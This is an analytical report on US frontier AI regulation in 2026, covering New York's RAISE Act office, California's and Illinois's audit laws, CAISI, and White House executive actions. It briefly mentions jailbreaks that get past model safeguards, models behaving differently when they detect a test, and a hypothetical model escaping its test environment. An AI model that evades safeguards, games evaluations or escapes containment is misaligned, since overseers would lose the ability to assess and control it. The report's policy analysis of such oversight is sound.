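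The choice makes a large difference, as this table illustrates with invented figures. In the example, the office costs $5 million a year, and the five developers that register have combined revenue of $500 billion.

| Developer | Assumed revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $1 million | $3 million |
| B | $150 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| C | $40 billion | $1 million | $400,000 |
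| D | $9 billion | $1 million | $90,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $1 million | $10,000 |

Developer E would pay $1 million under equal shares, a hundred times what it would pay under shares by revenue. But that is only 0.1 percent of its revenue, so the assessment is unlikely to drive any developer out of New York at this budget. Dividing the cost by revenue would also raise a dispute over whether to count the revenue of a whole corporate group or only that of its AI business. Counting the whole group would shift most of the cost to companies that earn their money from advertising or cloud computing.

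The act doesn't cap the office's budget. But the state constitution forbids payments from state funds without an appropriation, so the legislature can still limit what the office spends, regardless of how much developers owe. The clause also covers only the cost of administering the act's obligations, so taxpayers probably have to pay for the Attorney General's lawsuits.

### Why a financial regulator?

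AI safety is outside the department's usual work of regulating banks and insurers, but the department has relevant experience that a new agency would lack. It enforces the state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, and the law firm Jones Walker says it has a reputation for aggressive enforcement, in contrast to the emergency management office that California chose. It also routinely receives confidential reports from large companies with good lawyers, and charges those companies for its work.

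Some of this experience already concerns AI. In September 2026 a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models could require them to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Asking banks how they would withstand an AI-assisted attack gives the department a practical reason to learn what the models can do.

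Financial regulators also have established ways to share information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing financial regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports. The RAISE Act allows the office to send reports to other governments, so the proposal does not require amending the act. Keeping the reports confidential may be harder, because New York can exempt a report from its own public records law but not from another state's.

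One argument against the department is that its expertise covers only part of the job. Its staff should be able to tell a serious security plan from a poor one, because protecting model weights from thieves resembles protecting bank records. But knowing how to secure a network is little help in judging whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A regulator that cannot judge these things will tend to check that a framework covers every required topic without assessing how well it does so.

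The comparison to banking is also flawed because the office lacks most of a bank supervisor's powers, even though its department is used to supervising. Hiring excellent scientists would not change that. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books, and a bank that loses its charter cannot operate. The RAISE Act gives the office no express power to inspect a developer, test a model or withdraw permission to operate. When Hochul signed the original bill, her press release described an office that would evaluate large frontier developers, as law firms reported at the time, but the final text only gives it the task of implementing the act.

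Outside help may make up for some of the missing expertise. On 10 November 2026 Hochul announced a state research centre that will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The centre, at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus, will also train AI safety experts, some of whom the office could hire. But the RAISE Act does not give the centre a right to see unreleased models, so it will need developers' cooperation to study them.

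### The office before January 2027

The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced Marc Gilman as its deputy director and first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham University's law school. His background suits an office whose first job is to collect and check filings, but his appointment leaves open who will assess the technical claims in them.

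DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. The portal is behind a login, and the announcement named no company that had registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Outsiders should eventually be able to check the office's public list.

The Attorney General, Letitia James, is also preparing. In September her office publicized a portal for technology workers to report dangerous or illegal AI development. On 17 November she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The portal may also help DIGIT, since employees can report problems that a developer left out of its summaries. The final act has no whistleblower protections, so employees who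 come forward will have to rely on other laws.

The act sets no deadline for regulations, and its duties begin on 1 January whether or not the office has issued any. New York ordinarily requires 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in November or later could take effect by that date only as an emergency measure. Developers may therefore have to file and pay before they know how the office will calculate their shares. They also cannot be sure the act will last, because the White House opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws and has set up a task force to challenge them in court.

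## Approving the auditors: California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315

California and New York require developers to publish safety plans, but neither state has an agency with both the staff and the powers to judge whether a plan is any good. A government in that position could leave this judgment to private specialists and supervise them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

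In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, government chooses the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of a given harm, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators choose the methods, such as tests or inspections, and compete to find better and cheaper ones. A regulator that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialized knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not hold companies to what the public wants.

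The scheme needs an outcome that government can measure. A road safety agency can count crashes per million miles, but catastrophes from frontier models may be too rare to count. A private regulator whose clients had caused none in five years might be effective or just lucky. Government would have to rely on substitute measures, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, and choosing good measures takes some of the expertise it hoped private regulators would provide.

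### The 2025 version of SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. On 26 March he replaced the whole text with a variant of regulatory markets. In that version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces along with the later ones, California's Attorney General would designate one or more private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), for renewable terms of three years. An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would:

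- audit developers' precautions before and after they released a model
- address particular dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously
- get developers to disclose risks and incidents
- decide how long a certificate would last and which updates to a model would require a new one
- deal with developers that stopped complying after certification.

The Attorney General would assess the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan.

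Hadfield and Clark would require companies to use a private regulator, whereas certification under SB 813 was voluntary. The bill had the Attorney General decide whether a plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but did not define that phrase. A January 2026 version asked each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets. Private bodies would therefore have drafted the goals as well as the methods, although the state could have rejected them.

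The Attorney General could withdraw a designation on five grounds: the plan was materially misleading, the MRO systematically failed to follow it, the MRO lost its independence, new technology made its methods obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the bill did not explain how the Attorney General would learn of these problems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that an MRO would audit its own independence and report the result. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that probably only a handful of bodies had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them.

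### What a certificate was worth

The March text offered developers protection from lawsuits to persuade them to volunteer. A developer sued over an injury or property damage would have an affirmative defence if an MRO had certified the model at the time, so it would win even if it had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The committee illustrated this with a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue either the company or the developer. A company that buys certified AI would also have a reason not to look for problems, since not knowing about them would help it show that it had not intended harm.

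McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would accept the presumption until the victim produced evidence against it. This was a much smaller reward, because a victim who sues for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

The committee also warned that competition between MROs could lead to a "race to the bottom". Competition is supposed to improve methods, but a verifier can also attract clients by being lenient. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has since called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Lori Trahan's office quotes his statement in *What They're Saying* in support of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license such bodies. Accountability for outcomes is a reasonable answer to leniency where bad outcomes are frequent and small enough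 to learn from. But under SB 813, an MRO with low standards risked only losing its designation, and that might not have happened until a model it had certified did significant harm.

According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), Fathom also cited as precedents the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity frameworks, and the LEED rating for green buildings. These are weak support for this bill because the accounting board writes standards but does not audit anyone, the institute is a federal agency, and a LEED rating does not protect a builder from liability for structural failures.

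### What California enacted

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the legal protection. The private bodies were now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The main versions differed as follows.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence, except to intentional misconduct |
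| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes reasonable care until the victim produces contrary evidence |
| 5 January 2026 | A new state commission | None stated |
| 2 July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

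Legislators dropped the commission in late August amendments, as they had dropped SB 1047's Frontier Model Division in 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars. Both houses passed the amended bill by large majorities.

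According to the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028. Grounds to consider for suspending or ending one include false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The act sets no date for the first approval and provides no fees or appropriation to pay for the work. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence, but it need not report its findings about any model.

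Hiring an IVO is voluntary, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that the clause on lawsuits could make audits "a de facto expectation". The concern is reasonable because a victim's lawyer can ask why a developer skipped an assessment that its competitors bought, though lawyers could probably ask that without the clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the Senate committee in 2025 that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards.

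Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the outlet that she expected more required audits to follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier California bills that lost their audit requirements before passage, including SB 53, and finds that the state had enacted no such requirements by July 2026. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, a gap that SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to fill.

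### Illinois requires the audit

Under SB 813, California will approve verifiers, but developers don't have to use them. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires developers to hire an auditor but leaves them to find a qualified one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act.

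The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Illinois uses the same thresholds as California and New York: 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

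The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act, the reasons for them and how the developer could comply better. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

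Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends redacted copies to the state's Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A private firm that the developer hired will therefore know more than the state does. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those grounds might be in the redacted passages.

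### Following a plan and having a good one

The Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. Among other duties, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, so the audit covers whether the developer followed its own framework. This makes it a compliance audit rather than an adequacy assessment, which would evaluate whether the framework, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low.

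Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask the model 200 questions about making pathogens before each release, and to delay the release if the model answers more than ten usefully. A compliance auditor checks that staff asked the questions, scored the answers honestly and respected the limit. The audit doesn't cover whether the questions are hard enough or whether a model that answers nine of them is already dangerous. Developers have another reason to promise little, because they can easily pass an audit of a modest plan but might fail one of an ambitious plan and have to publish the failure.

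Compliance audits are still worth having. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check that a developer does what its framework promises, and an auditor can check this without settling scientific disputes about what counts as safe. The Illinois audit also tests the quality of the framework to some extent, because a framework that left out a required subject, such as the security of model weights, would not comply with the act.

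California's IVOs are closer to adequacy assessors. The act defines them by their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks, whereas it defines an ordinary AI audit as a check on the internal controls needed to comply with state law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, compared the IVO's task to checking a developer's homework. In June 2026 the company had proposed going further at the federal level, by giving evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and having them publish whether they found its risk report rigorous and agreed with its conclusions.

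### When the developer pays the auditor

In both states the developer chooses and pays the firm that examines it. A draft of SB 813 dated 24 August 2026 required IVOs to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company they assessed. Two days later, amendments removed the word "financial" and allowed payment at "reasonable market rates". Both laws ban fees that depend on the result, but a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to favour the result its client prefers.

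Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

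Congress responded to Enron by supervising auditors while still letting companies pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services an auditor may sell to its client and created a board that inspects audit firms' work. SB 813 partly follows this approach. It lets California suspend an IVO but gives the agency no express power to inspect the IVO's assessments. Illinois relies mainly on publication and on the ban on financial interests.

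A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a developer's internal controls.

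Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Auditors could still be vulnerable to pressure from developers, even though a developer that dismisses one will struggle to find another, because there are also few frontier developers to work for. An auditor that specializes in frontier developers and has two as clients could lose half its income if one dismissed it.

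Central payment would be useful even with few auditors. In its proposal, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, and Illinois already charges large frontier developers pro rata fees to cover the cost of administering its act. The legislature could fund the auditors with similar fees and let the state choose them, but the state would then need staff who could tell good auditors from bad ones.

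Another possible answer is to make auditors compensate victims when they carelessly approve bad practices, so that a lenient audit could cost them more than losing a client. But the damages from a catastrophe could far exceed what a small firm owns or an insurer would cover, so the threat of liability would have a limited effect, and it might keep good firms out of a market that needs them. Developers have more money and more control over the risk, which is a good reason to leave them liable as well. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have removed most of that liability for developers that obtained a certificate.

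## Federal standards without a regulator: CAISI and the White House task force

The auditors that Illinois will require and the verifiers that California will approve both need standards for checking developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US federal body best placed to help write them. CAISI can test models and recommend practices, but it cannot make a developer do anything. During 2026 the White House set up its own arrangements for frontier models, largely without CAISI. These were also voluntary, except in June, when the Commerce Department used export law against two models and their developer withdrew them.

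### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

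President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived because it did not depend on the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and presented the change as a break with regulation. CAISI's mandate is to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models.

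CAISI's standards are voluntary because Congress has never authorized it to issue binding ones. NIST, its parent agency, is mainly a measurement laboratory, and in 2020 Congress directed it to write a voluntary risk management framework for AI. A president cannot make the standards binding by executive order, because an order can tell agencies how to use the powers they have but cannot create new powers over private companies.

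Relying on consent may also affect what CAISI publishes. A developer that resents a critical report can stop sharing its models before release, so CAISI has a reason to be tactful. But it doesn't need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published a harsh evaluation of such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did.

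CAISI has also had little money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, its closest counterpart, has reported funding of £66 million a year (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound) and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI's team is much smaller. The British institute cannot compel developers to hand over models either, so its advantage is in how much testing it can do.

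### Voluntary review before release

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

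The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure that capability with classified benchmarks. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that companies such as banks and power grid operators can fix their software before attackers get similar tools.

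State laws define frontier models by compute, whereas the order uses a capability test, the kind Altman preferred in 2023. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could qualify if it was good enough at hacking. But the test is secret, so nobody outside the process can work out which models are covered. The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify.

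The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, the office that had been testing models since 2024.

The order cites only the president's general powers under the Constitution and federal law as its legal authority. Those powers allow him to direct agencies, but not to make a company hand over a model. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

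### Two models withdrawn under export law

Ten days later, on 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models without a Commerce Department licence. The restriction included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

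The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

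Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm considers two parts of the department's reasoning new:

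- The department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. Its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, and a bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the letter assumed.

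The government's second point is the weaker one, because someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The military intelligence ground also poorly supported a worldwide ban, since the regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered an Anthropic engineer from Canada.

Anthropic disputed the facts as well. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had described a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the demonstration had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The US government and the UK institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish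 its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other commitments, to detect and address security risks proactively. The news site MeriTalk reports that the company had added safeguards against cyber misuse.

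The episode shows that the June order's assurance about licensing gave developers little protection. The assurance governed only how to read one section of the order, and another clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

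An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A court can still decide whether the department exceeded its statutory authority, but has much less room to review whether the decision was reasonable.

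### The framework that stayed private

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 4 August officials went through a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the document (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

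The framework had no legal authority beyond the order, so developers could lawfully ignore it. But they had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Both companies may have wanted the help, but the June letter gave them another reason to cooperate.

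### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

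1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

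Large companies manage financial risk in much the same way. The arrangement's weakness is that all four layers belong to the company or work for it. The accord lacks the government examiner that bank supervisors add.

No statute backs the accord, and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

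A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is now following up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

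Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system could cover more than the state laws in California and New York, which leave out most incidents in which nobody is hurt. But no federal statute on AI incidents requires developers to report them. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", although the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

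The president can create a task force to coordinate his own officials, but this doesn't give the task force any power over companies. Its members do have legal powers in their regular jobs. For instance, the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would risk a lawsuit.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

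These dates have no legal force either, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. If each company also writes its own minimum, six auditors could approve six quite different levels of safety. CAISI would be the obvious body to write a common minimum.

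### How voluntary standards gain force

A voluntary standard can become hard to refuse, most directly through government purchasing. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information does not bind companies by itself, but defence contracts require suppliers to follow it, and a supplier that falsely claims to have done so can owe the government triple damages. The same could happen with AI tests. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Those terms need tests to give them a definite meaning, and a contract could specify CAISI's.

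Government purchasing influences only companies that want the government's business, and officials can use it for other purposes. In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can cause a company to lose defence work. Just Security notes that the designation led some observers to suspect that Anthropic was singled out in the June letter for reasons other than safety.

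Export licensing rules apply even to companies that sell nothing to the government. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence or, as in June, lift a restriction after a company makes promises. This is how Anthropic came to accept commitments that no AI safety law required. Other developers could not easily tell from those commitments what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

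State law gives federal standards a third route, despite the administration's hostility to state AI laws, which Trump set out in a December 2025 order. New York and California both refer to federal standards in their rules on incident reports and frameworks. This works well for documents that CAISI publishes. Classified standards would be harder to use this way, because a state could hardly designate a framework that its residents are not allowed to read, and a developer could not explain publicly how it met a classified benchmark.

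Secrecy also weakens the effect on negligence suits. A victim's lawyer can cite the accord's four layers, like any published guidance, but may never obtain the August framework. Developers cannot rely too heavily on the accord in their defence, because following industry custom does not prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

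### A statute for CAISI

The Commerce Department renamed CAISI without asking Congress and could presumably close it the same way. In June 2026 the House Science Committee prepared two texts that would make this harder. The first, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is a draft dated 16 June and has no bill number. A revised text followed on 22 June, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would replace the whole bill. Neither text has legal force.

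Either text would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. "Security" would replace "Standards" in the current name, and the abbreviation would remain CAISI. The drafters seem to have chosen the new name late, since the entry that both texts add to the law's table of contents still uses the current one.

The center would test models for national and economic security risks under voluntary agreements, study attacks such as jailbreaks and model theft, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. It would also help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and check whether developers adopted them. The two texts differ on several points.

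| | 16 June draft | 22 June substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Covered frontier systems", which the center would define by their capabilities and requirements | "Covered artificial intelligence systems" with national or economic security implications, which it would define together with intelligence and other agencies |
| Standards | The director helps to develop them and publishes them | The director helps to develop them |
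| Testing agreements | Open to any organization able to develop or evaluate such systems | Closed to organizations located in a foreign adversary |
| Existing duties to report to government | The text preserves them expressly | No such clause |

The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the Under Secretary who heads NIST, would appoint the director within three months. The director would need relevant experience but not Senate confirmation, and would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director would still have some influence, because the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Such a law would have made it harder to write an order like that of 2 June without involving CAISI.

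Both texts deny the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center could not demand a model, inspect a developer, fine it or delay a release. A separate June draft would have given CAISI's director regulatory duties.

The confidentiality clause would also restrict other regulators. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Suppose a developer told the center that a model had escaped its test environment. New York's office could not build a case on what the center had learned. The developer might also argue that the state could not use the same facts even if it had obtained them itself. The 16 June draft weakened that argument by preserving state reporting duties, but the substitute dropped that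 protection. Some confidentiality is necessary, since developers will not volunteer problems to a body that passes them to prosecutors. But the substitute should make clear that a state can use facts it obtains independently, even if the developer has also reported them to the center.

Both texts authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The yearly amount is twice what Congress allowed in 2024 but less than a quarter of the British institute's £66 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which is high for government but modest compared with pay at frontier developers. The section would expire five years after enactment.

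### Speed, secrecy and discretion

The best argument for the White House's approach is its speed. The six companies had dates for hiring auditors about nine weeks after they signed the accord. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and rules that take so long may describe models that nobody uses any more. If a model can break into hospitals or power stations, waiting for a public comment period would be reckless. Cooperation can also produce better information, because engineers have less reason to hide a problem when they expect help rather than a fine.

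The June episode supports part of this argument. The government acted within hours or days of a warning, the developer complied at once, and both models were due back on the market in under three weeks with stronger safeguards. It is less clear that the government was right to act. If Anthropic's account is correct, customers around the world lost access to two models because of a weakness that competitors' products shared. A process with published criteria would have required officials to explain why those products could stay on sale.

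The government has good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and might also help attackers. Those reasons do not apply to the rest of the August framework. Without revealing the test questions, the government could publish who decides that a model is covered, how long a review lasts, what a developer can do if it disagrees and how officials choose trusted partners. The choice of partners is especially important because a company with early access to a powerful model gains an advantage over its competitors.

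Discretion is a problem even when officials use it well. A developer that cannot predict what will trigger an intervention has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration, but this does not make its models safe. Companies that were not at the August meeting are even worse off. The arrangements are also fragile, because a president can withdraw an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, and a company can leave a voluntary accord just as quickly.

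Anthropic, the company that the June letter hurt, wanted the government's power to stop a release written into a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Senator Josh Hawley, who supported the June order, wanted Congress to go further and make the reviews mandatory.

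## Federal proposals for licensing, pre-release review or a new department

Hawley had wanted mandatory rules well before the June 2026 order. In September 2023, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal published a framework for an AI law, without legal text. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

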